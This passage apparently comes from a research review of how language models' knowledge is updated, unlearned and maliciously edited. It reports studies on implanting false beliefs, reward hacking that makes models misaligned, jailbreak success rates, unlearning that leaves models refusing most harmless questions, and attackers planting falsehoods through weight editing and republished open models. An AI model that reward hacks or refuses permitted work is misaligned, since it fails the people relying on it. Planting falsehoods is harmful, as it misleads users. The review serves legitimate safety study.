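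Synthetic documents produced much deeper belief. The models applied most of the facts in practical tasks, defended them in debate and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Giving them more time to reason made little difference. They were less consistent about the absurd facts. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

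To examine the models' internal representations, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on every event from after the training cutoff and on three of the five false versions of earlier events. So recent events that contradict nothing in the training data, which are the facts developers most often need to add, seem to be the easiest to implant deeply. The result may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose surprising real events, and the false versions, in which those events never happened, seemed plausible to the model from the start.

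#### Cheaper and deeper beliefs

It is expensive to write thousands of documents for every fact and train a model on them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many invented facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted on it without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. By this measure, the original model believed the facts 9% of the time on simple questions, compared with 65% for a model trained on 100 facts and 86% for one trained on 10,000.

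These beliefs were weaker than those from separate training on each fact, especially when a user pushed back. The model also tended to cite the prompt as its source for events after its training cutoff. This was a failure for the researchers, who want to give models false beliefs for safety tests, but citing the source of a recent fact is useful to a developer who wants current answers. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool, not a way to update products.

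They also found a side effect of training on synthetic documents that ordinary editing tests would miss. Models trained in the usual way on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, though their scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed. The shared model kept most of its ability to make this distinction.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. It studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways. Earlier work had prevented this by telling models in their training prompts that the hacking was acceptable. Jose and Stastny instead tried to implant that idea beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented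 reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

The model appeared to accept the idea, expressing it when asked directly, applying it in related tasks and defending it in debate. The researchers then trained it on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On a combined measure of misalignment, models with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and models without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The implanted belief did not reduce misalignment, although a prompt with a similar message did. When the researchers used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to hack did adopt those views.

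The implanted idea was a judgement about what is acceptable, and the result might differ for a plain fact such as a chancellor's name. Still, it suggests that synthetic documents are better at adding a connection than at overriding one the model already has. If so, replacing old medical advice that appears thousands of times in the training data would be harder than adding a recent event. Developers also keep training models after updating them, and an update that passes today's tests may not shape later learning as a genuine belief would.

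### How reliable would an update have to be?

Suppose a medical model answers all 16,501 Cochrane questions correctly except the 512 whose verdicts changed, where it gives the outdated verdict. An update that corrected all 512 would leave the model with just as many errors if it also spoiled 3.2% of the other answers. The best methods in Jung and colleagues' test lowered GPT-J's score on similar facts by 10 to 13 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since that test involved 10,000 edits and the test facts were chosen for their similarity to the edited ones. But when a model is already mostly right, an update that spoils even a small share of its correct answers can do more harm than good, and that share shrinks as the model gets more accurate.

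Reworded questions would cause further errors. In the same test, even the best method left the old answer more likely than the new one for almost 5% of rewordings. At that rate, rewording 512 medical questions would produce about 24 outdated answers. Some would be harmless, but others might concern a dangerous dose, so the average success rate is a poor measure of safety.

A developer can test an updated model and discard any update that fails, which makes imperfect methods more useful. But the tests cover only the questions someone thought to write. They would have to include rewordings of the updated fact, its consequences, questions about the past and a broad sample of unrelated knowledge, and the developer would have to repeat them after any further training. None of the studies described here shows a method passing all of these tests when it replaces a model's existing mistakes with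 true facts.

Current evidence best supports using synthetic documents to update a small number of recent, plausible facts, but it does not support correcting thousands of entrenched errors in the weights of a model that people rely on for medical advice.

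## Can false or dangerous knowledge be deleted for good?

Unlike updating a fact, deleting it doesn't require teaching the model a new answer. Existing methods can stop a model from giving the old answer, but they usually leave the knowledge in its weights, and a little further training often brings the answer back. Suppressing the answer may be enough when a medical assistant repeats a myth, but not when a developer wants to keep weapons knowledge from people who can retrain the model.

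### How unlearning methods work

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie*, an example that Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use in *What Should LLMs Forget*. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It adjusts the weights to minimise

average of log P(old answer | question)

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because dividing the probability of "Carrie" by ten lowers its logarithm by 2.3 however small the probability already is. With no replacement specified, the model may name another novel or write nonsense, and if the training goes on too long, it writes nonsense about everything else too. Part of the damage occurs because gradient ascent makes every word in "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" less likely, although only the last word carries the fact.

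Most methods therefore add a second term to protect the retain set:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

The retaining loss rises when the model gets worse at the retain set, or when its predictions there drift from the original model's. λ sets how much this loss counts. The forgetting and retaining losses often require opposite changes to the same weights, so developers usually have to accept that the model will keep some of the unwanted knowledge or lose some of its other abilities.

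*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) limits the damage by treating the old answer as one that a user has rejected. Its forgetting loss is

(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = P(old answer) now ÷ P(old answer) before unlearning

The setting β controls how the pressure fades as r falls. At the start, r is 1 and NPO applies as much pressure as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the pressure falls to 18% of that level once the old answer is ten times less likely, and to 2% once it is a hundred times less likely. The model therefore collapses much more slowly, but NPO, like gradient ascent, doesn't specify a new answer.

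*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. If h(x) is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for a text x, RMU minimises

average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, h₀ is the original model's activity and α balances the two terms. The first term scrambles what later layers receive when the unwanted topic comes up, and the second keeps the activity for other texts as it was. The model then tends to answer a question about King's first novel with gibberish.

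Another approach finds a direction in the weights and subtracts it. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy knows the material even better, and calculates

new weights = original weights − λ × (copy's weights − original weights)

Moving away from the copy should undo what the forget set taught, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier λ. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) report a test on news articles in which subtraction instead raised the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word from 58 to 77.

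In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers about deleted material for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.1 before unlearning, 1.0 after NPO, 0.4 after gradient ascent with a retaining term, and 0.3 after RMU. Training the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know" raised the score to 7.3. With the other three methods, users would often get broken text instead of an answer or a refusal.

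### Removal and suppression

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent, NPO and weight subtraction as attempts at removal, and RMU and refusal training as suppression. But they argue that gradient ascent and its variants also mostly suppress knowledge.

Some of the evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a model on some of them and be sure it has never seen the others. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the model should process a forgotten author like one it had never been trained on. Instead, its internal activity for forgotten authors moved far away from its activity for both unfamiliar and retained ones. The model still detected the material it was meant to forget, and apparently treated it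 as a cue to stop answering properly. When a question about a forgotten author appeared next to an ordinary question, the model tended to fail the ordinary one too.

Researchers have also recovered supposedly deleted knowledge. In one experiment cited by Ren and colleagues, researchers recovered 54% of it without access to the model's weights. Such figures may overstate how much knowledge survived deletion, because the strongest recovery techniques can make a model produce text it never learned.

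Stronger evidence comes from *relearning*, the return of supposedly deleted knowledge after a little further training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave unlearned models further training that did not include the answers to the test questions. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after further training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

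A model that had lost the facts should still do badly after the further training. But for facts from the original training, accuracy returned close to its original level with every unlearning method, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. Accuracy on the forget set was high again even when stronger unlearning had cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions.

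Relearning can also happen by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training on harmless data can bring back deleted examples even when the data contains none of them. Developers and companies that adapt their models routinely train them further, so a deletion can fail without an attack.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why deleted knowledge can return. Existing methods mainly change the dominant directions in a model's internal activity, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor directions last longer, and a method that targets them significantly reduced the return of knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

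Other recent methods have had mixed results. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, with a language model judging answers about invented authors. Its closest rival scored 0.83, but relearning weakened both methods. Yang and colleagues report that relearning weakened their own method very little. Many of these tests train the model on the forget set itself, which would teach the facts even to a model that had never seen them. A fair test therefore gives the same training to a model retrained without the forget set, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does. That paper's method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but not as well as the retrained model.

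A model can also infer a deleted fact from facts it still has, without any training. Suppose the identity of Anna's mother has been deleted, but not the facts that Ben is Anna's full brother and Clara is Ben's mother. The model can still infer that Clara is Anna's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether four methods could delete 55 facts about family relationships thoroughly enough to prevent this. No method, on any of four models, scored at least 0.8 both for thorough deletion and for accuracy on the facts that were supposed to be kept. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on biographical facts, because the relationships were closer to the deleted facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such tests to more kinds of multi-step reasoning, since most earlier tests covered only simple chains.

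### False and planted facts

After a developer deletes a false fact, the model should ideally answer as it would have if it had never learned the falsehood. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RESTOR*. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and made false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained a model on 3,000 passages in which each falsehood appeared about 60 times, then tried to undo the effect with unlearning methods that had no access to the true facts.

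Gradient ascent made the model forget the false answers but did poorly at restoring the true ones. NPO restored them in most cases, perhaps because its updates shrink once the false answer becomes unlikely, so it disturbs less of the model's original knowledge. Restoration worked best for facts the model had originally been confident about. It worked less well when the passages mixed falsehoods with unrelated true statements, as real documents usually do.

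The design makes restoration easier than it would often be in practice, because the model learned the truth before the falsehood. A model that learned both during its original training has no earlier correct state to return to, so after a deletion it can give the true answer only if other documents taught it. Updating is more direct when the developer knows the correct answer, but deletion is more useful for a batch of bad documents when nobody has time to write a correction for every claim.

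Developers can seldom find the whole batch. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Shashwat Goel and colleagues use the term *corrective unlearning* for undoing the effects of manipulated data after finding only a small part of it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) expresses the difficulty as a fraction:

γ = manipulated examples found ÷ all manipulated examples

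If someone plants 1,000 documents containing a falsehood in the training data and the developer finds 200, then γ, the fraction found, is 0.2. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the forget set, which here is those 200 documents. That model would still be trained on the other 800 and might go on repeating the falsehood, so it is the wrong standard. A successful method has to generalise from the documents the developer found to the ones still hidden.

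Deleting knowledge for good has proved difficult with existing methods. *Potion* (2024) reports that in tests by Goel and colleagues, two leading methods failed, while a third had limited success and severely damaged the model. *Potion*'s improved version of the third method reduced the loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Both studies used image models, so they are only indirect evidence about false statements in language models.

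*Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to find the hidden data instead. Starting from as little as one affected example, it estimates which training examples caused the bad behaviour and retrains the model without them. This undid several poisoning attacks, but developers of large language models want to avoid the expense of retraining.

A developer who knows which claim is false may not need to find every document that contains it. They could instead write new examples of the claim for the forget set. The RESTOR experiments give some reason for optimism, since unlearning worked better when Rezaei and colleagues isolated the false statements from the surrounding text.

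### Dangerous knowledge

Researchers often measure the deletion of dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that guessed would score about 25%. They use another test, MMLU, which covers general academic subjects, to see what else the model has lost. Yang and colleagues give these scores for Zephyr 7B, a small open model:

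| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.6% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 30.7% | 50.1% |
| RMU | 25.6% | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 25.7% | 27.4% | 52.6% |

All three methods brought biology scores close to chance, but reduced general knowledge by 6 to 9 percentage points. Newer methods may reduce it less. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete removal on WMDP with a loss of only 1.7% in general ability. The method changes only layers that appear to store knowledge, and mostly avoids directions used for the retained knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports scores close to chance, with less loss of general knowledge than more aggressive methods cause.

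A model that scores near chance no longer reliably picks the right option, but it may still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger included WMDP questions in their relearning tests, and accuracy on them also returned close to its original level.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to remove the knowledge physically. Some models contain many *experts*, blocks of weights of which only a few are active at a time. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts and cuts them out before the developer delivers the model. Evidently not all of the knowledge moves, since a light round of RMU is then applied to what is left. Before any later training, the model had lost about as much hazardous knowledge as models treated with the strongest other methods. Most of the other knowledge it lost was in related subjects.

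Even if a developer removed every dangerous fact from a model, the model might still be able to do something dangerous. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as specific facts and patterns, from capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. A model with no stored examples of a software exploit might still devise one because it understands programming. A developer can't delete that understanding without ruining the model for ordinary work.

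Barez and colleagues did not test this, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harmless experiment on a similar question in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms in three open models, including Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. They then gave the models programming problems with time limits that called for the suppressed algorithm. The models could run code, get feedback on failed attempts and try again.

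Without hints, the models rebuilt 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. The simpler ones were the easiest to rebuild. Gemma 4 12B succeeded in 88% of its attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm, but no model rebuilt Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Step-by-step hints in plain language raised Gemma's average success rate from 35% to 73%, and with them it solved at least one problem for every algorithm.

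Some of the successes may reflect leftover memory, because the models still revealed the forgotten algorithms in roughly 4% to 10% of the researchers' probes. Some of the failures may also come from losing a familiar cue. The original models were much less successful when they were prevented from writing an algorithm's name, even though they still had the knowledge.

The three models were also small, and larger ones would probably rebuild more. But a model can test a program immediately, which it can't do with a laboratory procedure. The results suggest that models can reconstruct simple skills from harmless pieces. Deletion may protect better against complicated skills, unless the user can supply the missing steps.

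### Personal data

Personal data is the easiest target to define. Someone who asks a company to erase their data can give their name and often identify the documents that mention them, and the developer can put those documents in the forget set. Few other facts depend on a private person's address, so deleting it precisely should do little harm to the model's other knowledge.

Deletion can still be difficult to carry out. Qiu and colleagues distinguish deleting particular passages from deleting everything about a person, which is much harder because facts about one person overlap with facts about others. It is also unclear what someone requesting deletion should submit. In 2025, Ren and colleagues looked for a commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning and found none whose practice could settle the question.

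Deletion requests also keep arriving, and the damage to the model adds up. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each deletion makes a model 3% less useful, 20 deletions in a row could reduce its usefulness by about 45%. A company would also struggle to prove that it had complied with a request. Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats data as either deleted or not, whereas existing tests can give only a probability.

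### Which uses are realistic?

In January 2025, Barez and colleagues rated privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. They thought unlearning could also help remove the effects of poisoned data, but could not reliably control dangerous capabilities or change a model's values. They concluded that unlearning should be one part of a broader safety system.

Their warning about relearning has the firmest support. It is based on several experiments, including Deeb and Roger's, and later studies have confirmed it. Experiments also support their warning that gradient ascent damages unrelated abilities.

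The argument for using unlearning to protect privacy is mostly that specific data points are easier to identify than capabilities. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that unlearning removes personal facts more completely than other facts. Personal facts learned in the original training may be just as easy to recover.

Barez and colleagues' claim that models can rebuild capabilities from harmless knowledge was also an argument rather than an experimental result. They suggest, for example, that a model might find another way to make a harmful chemical after the method it learned is deleted. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives this idea some support, but only for algorithms.

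Barez and colleagues argue for doubting that deleting knowledge can remove a bad value, but they report no experiment that tried it. OpenAI later improved misaligned models by weakening the "toxic persona" feature, which complicates the argument. But that feature represents a kind of character, not a fact about the world, so the result doesn't show that deleting facts would improve a model's values.

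### How close do the best methods come to retraining?

Researchers can compare unlearning with retraining when the models and forget sets are small. Cong and colleagues did this on MUSE-News, a benchmark in which a model must forget a collection of news articles. The ideal privacy leakage score is 0. If the score is far from 0 in either direction, someone may be able to tell that the articles were once in the training data.

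| Model | Repeats deleted text | Answers questions about it | Privacy leakage | Keeps other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −98.7 | 55.5 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 108.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 97.7 | 49.6 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

Gradient ascent got perfect forgetting scores by destroying the model. EASE, Cong and colleagues' new method, came within a point of the retrained model on questions about the deleted articles. It repeated less of the articles' text than the retrained model did, which suggests that it suppressed too much. It also lost about six points on other knowledge. Its privacy leakage was much lower than that of NPO or RMU but still far from zero.

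The results on TOFU were similar. When Llama 2 7B had to forget 10% of the invented authors, EASE and retraining both scored 0.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness. EASE scored 0.65 on forget quality, which compares a model's behaviour on the deleted authors with the retrained model's, while the retrained model scored 1.00. In both benchmarks, researchers added the knowledge in a short round of extra training, and Ren and colleagues note that such knowledge is easier to control than what a model learned originally.

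EASE does not actually delete anything from the model. It trains two small helper models. The deletion helper learns the forget set along with similar material that the model should keep, and the compensation helper learns only the similar material. As the main model writes, EASE corrects its score for each possible next token:

corrected score = original score − β₁ × deletion helper's score + β₂ × compensation helper's score

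So the method that best imitated a retrained model in this comparison leaves the original weights unchanged. That could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it gives no protection against someone who has a copy of the weights and can leave out the correction.

### What should a model say about a deleted fact?

Yang and colleagues want models to refuse clearly when asked about deleted material. They train the model to be much less confident about that material than about everything else, and replace its answer with a refusal when its confidence is too low. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method detected every test question about deleted material. However, it works by keeping deleted material distinguishable from the rest. A model retrained without that material would have no special reaction to it, and Ren and colleagues treat such a distinction as a sign that a model has not really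 forgotten.

Before any deletion, a model asked about invented facts, which it never learned, spreads its probability over many possible answers. Xu, Qu and colleagues train the model to be similarly uncertain about deleted facts, and also reward it for refusing to answer.

Cong and colleagues object that deletion methods often shouldn't aim for refusal or uncertainty, because other documents may still support an answer. Suppose a model retrained without the deleted data would give a set of answers a combined probability of 30%, and a deletion method forces that down to 5%. The two models differ by at least 25 percentage points on those answers. But if the method suppresses too few answers, the model can still express the deleted fact in other words.

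The best response depends on why the developer deleted the information. For dangerous knowledge, a refusal makes sense even if a retrained model could have pieced the answer together, because the developer wants to withhold the answer whatever its source. For a private person's address, the model should respond as it would about any stranger, since a special refusal would reveal that something had been deleted. If the developer deleted a false claim that a remedy cures a disease, and other documents show that the remedy doesn't work, the model should say so.

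## Can changing what a model knows make it less safe?

Deleting a fact from a model can put some users at risk even when the deletion works perfectly. For example, if a developer deletes the fact that mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner releases a toxic gas, the model may fail to warn a user who is about to combine them. Well-meant changes can also disrupt a model's refusals, and a malicious editor can use the same methods to insert false information.

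### Losing the warning along with the danger

Barez and colleagues argue that deleting dual-use knowledge can create "blind spots" in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that no longer understands a type of software vulnerability may fail to recognise it in new code, or may introduce it into code that the model writes. They report no experiment testing this.

A warning usually needs less detail than an attack. Warning someone that two products are dangerous to mix doesn't require knowing how to make the most gas from them, so a precise deletion could remove the instructions and keep the warning. Current methods are not that precise. RMU, for instance, targets a whole topic, so it can also affect answers to requests for safety advice, which mention the same substances as requests for instructions.

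The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, deletion mostly damaged knowledge of related subjects. Gemma 4's accuracy on the subjects closest to hazardous biology was about 60% afterwards, whether the researchers removed experts from the model or used RMU. A model would probably need some knowledge of those subjects to recognise a biological hazard.

*SoSBench* (2025) tests how models handle dangerous requests in six scientific fields. After RMU, two models gave slightly fewer harmful answers, but mainly because they had become worse at biology, and the benefit did not carry over to other fields. The same study found that models' harmless responses to such requests are mostly due to safety training and only occasionally due to a lack of knowledge. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, and deleting knowledge might weaken that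 ability too.

Neither study tested whether the altered models could still give warnings. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could describe accidents that are about to happen, or supply code with known flaws, and count how many the model catches before and after a deletion. The result would matter most for common hazards such as cleaning products, because almost everyone uses them, while few people need a warning about a rare pathogen.

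### Safety, refusal and usefulness

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, tested whether unlearning makes models safer without side effects. They applied seven methods to three open models, using 1,400 examples of harmful content as the forget set. They then tested the models on harmful requests, ten kinds of *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They counted only a clear refusal as a safe response to a harmful request, so blank or garbled text did not count.

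The table shows their results for Llama 2 Chat 7B. Ethos and SKU are more elaborate forms of weight subtraction.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless questions refused | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.2% | 53.3% | 8.0% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 92.5% | 12.5% | 99.7% | 3.55 |
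| NPO | 92.8% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 4.07 |
| Weight subtraction | 92.2% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 95.3% | 22.1% | 57.2% | 4.27 |
| RMU | 67.7% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 5.06 |
| SKU | 66.7% | 52.3% | 8.9% | 5.25 |

Every method that made the model refuse more harmful requests also made it refuse at least 46% of the harmless questions. RMU and SKU avoided this side effect but did not make the model safer. The researchers call this conflict between safety, excessive refusal and usefulness a trilemma.

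The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge. Gradient ascent almost halved its conversation score but lowered its average score on the other ability tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, only from 51.3 to 47.9. In conversation, the altered models often criticised a user's wording or refused to answer.

The drop in successful jailbreaks probably came from the model learning to refuse anything that sounded dangerous, although the researchers credit it to the erasure of harmful knowledge. In their own analysis, gradient ascent moved the model's internal activity for harmful requests towards the pattern it shows when it refuses, and did the same for harmless questions. Consistent with this, the methods substantially improved safety only in Llama 2 Chat, the only one of the three models already trained on human preferences.

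Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, report a much better balance. Their method protects the parts of a model that matter most for useful answers. It gives each weight in the MLP layers a score:

importance = average over useful examples of | weight × gradient of the error |

The gradient measures how quickly the error changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. The method locks the most important 80% of weights and applies gradient ascent to the rest until the harmful answers are unlikely enough.

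One automated jailbreak's success rate against Llama 2 Chat fell from 11.5% to 4.2%, and another's fell from 20.8% to 6.5%. A third attack still succeeded 71% of the time, down from 92%. Average accuracy on five ability tests barely changed, from 57.54% to 57.51%.

However, Shi and colleagues did not test the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous. They counted an attack as a failure if the reply contained typical refusal words, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The conversation score fell only from 6.35 to 6.26, which is somewhat reassuring because in the other study it fell sharply when models refused too much.

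It is also unclear how much the choice of weights matters. Locking random weights instead of the selected ones raised a jailbreak's success rate from 1.2% to 2.2% and lowered average accuracy from 57.9% to 57.4%. Most of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

The goal in both studies was to remove harmful answers. A developer who deletes an outdated treatment guideline would have little reason to put dangerous-sounding requests in the forget set, so the deletion is less likely to make the model refuse excessively.

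### Do harmless edits weaken refusals?

In the summary of *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning that editing significantly weakens safety, even in models with safety training. Their results are milder, with safety scores falling "to a certain extent" after a few dozen factual edits. They tested whether models choose true answers over common misconceptions and whether they can identify toxic text, but not whether they refuse harmful requests. With many editing methods, the scores also improved at 100 edits, which is hard to explain if the tests measure safety reliably.

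Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested refusals more directly in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They used AlphaEdit to make up to 10,000 factual edits to each of four models, testing the models after every 1,000. Their safety test mixed requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones it should answer. Llama 3 8B started with the best score and kept it for about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the other three models, which had started low. Two of those, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, are plain text predictors with no refusal training, so they refused few requests even before editing.

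The drop in Llama 3's safety score was part of a wider collapse in its performance. Over the same 10,000 edits, its score on a general knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and on a reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The safety score also counts both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as mistakes, so it doesn't show which became more common. The models' writing was already often incoherent after 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a software fault was the cause.

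Thousands of edits can damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests along with its other abilities, but these studies give little reason to think that a few accurate corrections would. The content of an edit may matter more than the number of edits. In a 2024 experiment by Rima Hazra and colleagues, editing a model to give an unethical answer made it give more unethical answers, including on other topics. This resembles emergent misalignment, and it suggests how someone could misuse editing.

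### Planting falsehoods on purpose

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that researchers have largely overlooked this danger. Changing ten facts in a model with seven billion weights took less than seven seconds with one method, after some preparatory training, and almost three minutes with another. The software is free and comes with examples. The edits are hard to notice because the model can otherwise behave normally, and a user who spots a planted falsehood will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

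Anyone can also download an open model, alter it and publish the new version under a similar name, and the platforms that host these models don't verify how the publisher changed them. Youssef and colleagues imagine a model that summarises news better but also contains edits that favour a political view.

Experiments, mostly from 2024, show that editing what a model knows can make it less safe. Canyu Chen and colleagues found it easier to plant everyday falsehoods, such as the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, than obscure technical ones. Planting a single sexist sentence in Llama 3 also made it more biased in most of the other categories they tested, which included race and religion. In simulated groups of models, Tianjie Ju and colleagues found that planted falsehoods spread from edited models to unedited ones through conversation.

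More recently, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B after planting false facts in it with ROME. The model gave the false answer to 99% of direct questions, up from 22% before the edits. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, its answers matched the planted facts only 21% of the time, up from 16%. Malicious edits are therefore often as shallow as well-meant ones. For example, a model edited to give a false name for the German chancellor might still name the real chancellor's party.

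The researchers also report success rates of about 70% on such questions for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but they did this by supplying false facts along with the question, which leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged. An attacker using this method would have to control what the model reads.

Models answered more multi-step questions correctly when the planted facts reflected real changes in the world than when they were invented. Llama 3 edited with ROME, for example, answered 46% correctly for real changes and 21% for invented facts. Mao and colleagues conclude that editing works better when the update is plausible, which would also make a plausible lie easier to plant. But the questions about real changes were easier, since 76% of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of those about invented facts.

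Standard ability tests would probably not reveal a small number of malicious edits. Planting five false facts in Llama 3 lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 62.2% to 61.1%. A more specific test did find damage from the editing method ROME, which preserved only 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same. In the same test, WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, planted every falsehood without changing any of the other answers, although it had barely worked in the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

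### What does editing add for an attacker?

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can undo safety training, so editing gives little extra help to someone who wants a model to give dangerous instructions. Editing also may not be the best way to make a model believe something false. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on invented documents produced much deeper beliefs than the editing method AlphaEdit did.

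Editing makes it easier to insert a specific falsehood into a model. According to Youssef and colleagues, most editing methods need only one example of a fact, while fine-tuning needs hundreds. They also point out that many tools for finding bias and misinformation are designed to detect systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show. For example, a model with one false belief about one company's drug could pass a broad audit.

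Outsiders cannot change the weights of the products most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude. But Youssef and colleagues note that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often run open models themselves, and their readers may receive planted claims without knowing a model was involved. An employee with access to a company's weights could also alter a popular product.

These risks are a reason for developers to control who can change their models and to keep track of the changes. They don't give developers a strong reason to stop correcting their own models, because the editing software is already public and an attacker gains nothing when a developer updates a medical guideline.

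### Detecting and undoing edits

The simplest safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer publishes the original model's fingerprint, users can check that they have an exact copy. That fingerprint doesn't help people who want a modified version, such as one trained for legal work. For modified models, Youssef and colleagues want someone to verify that each one results only from the training its publisher describes.

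An inspector who has the original weights can look for an edit by subtracting them from the modified ones. A single ROME edit stands out because it is a rank-one change to one matrix. If the publisher has also fine-tuned the model, many other weights will have changed too, and the edit will be much harder to find.

Other detectors look for signs of editing in a model's internal activity or in the probabilities of its answers. Mao and colleagues detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but their detector needed training for each editing method and did not work well on unfamiliar ones. The inspector also has to ask about the edited fact, and nobody can test every claim a model might make.

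Undoing an edit is harder than detecting it. Mao and colleagues could partly undo the effect of false facts supplied in a prompt, but they regard changes to the weights as difficult to undo without the original model. Other work, including *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), addresses this problem. The easiest solution for a developer is to keep a copy of every version of the model.

Youssef and colleagues also suggest building models that lose their general abilities if anyone edits them without a secret key, though they acknowledge that this may be difficult. The key would keep outsiders from making changes, but its owner could still plant a falsehood.

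Even a detector that caught every edit would flag honest corrections along with lies. Some researchers have trained classifiers to tell the two apart, but an edit that corrects a drug dose and one that falsifies it can look the same in the weights, so someone still has to know which dose is right.

### Who decides what is incorrect?

That is easy to settle for a drug dose with a well-established limit or the name of the German chancellor. It is harder when experts disagree. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while Britain's National Health Service invites women every three years from the age of 50. Both bodies have reviewed the evidence, and neither recommendation is simply an error. Governments can also disagree about basic facts. Russia claims Crimea, but Ukraine and most other countries do not accept this.

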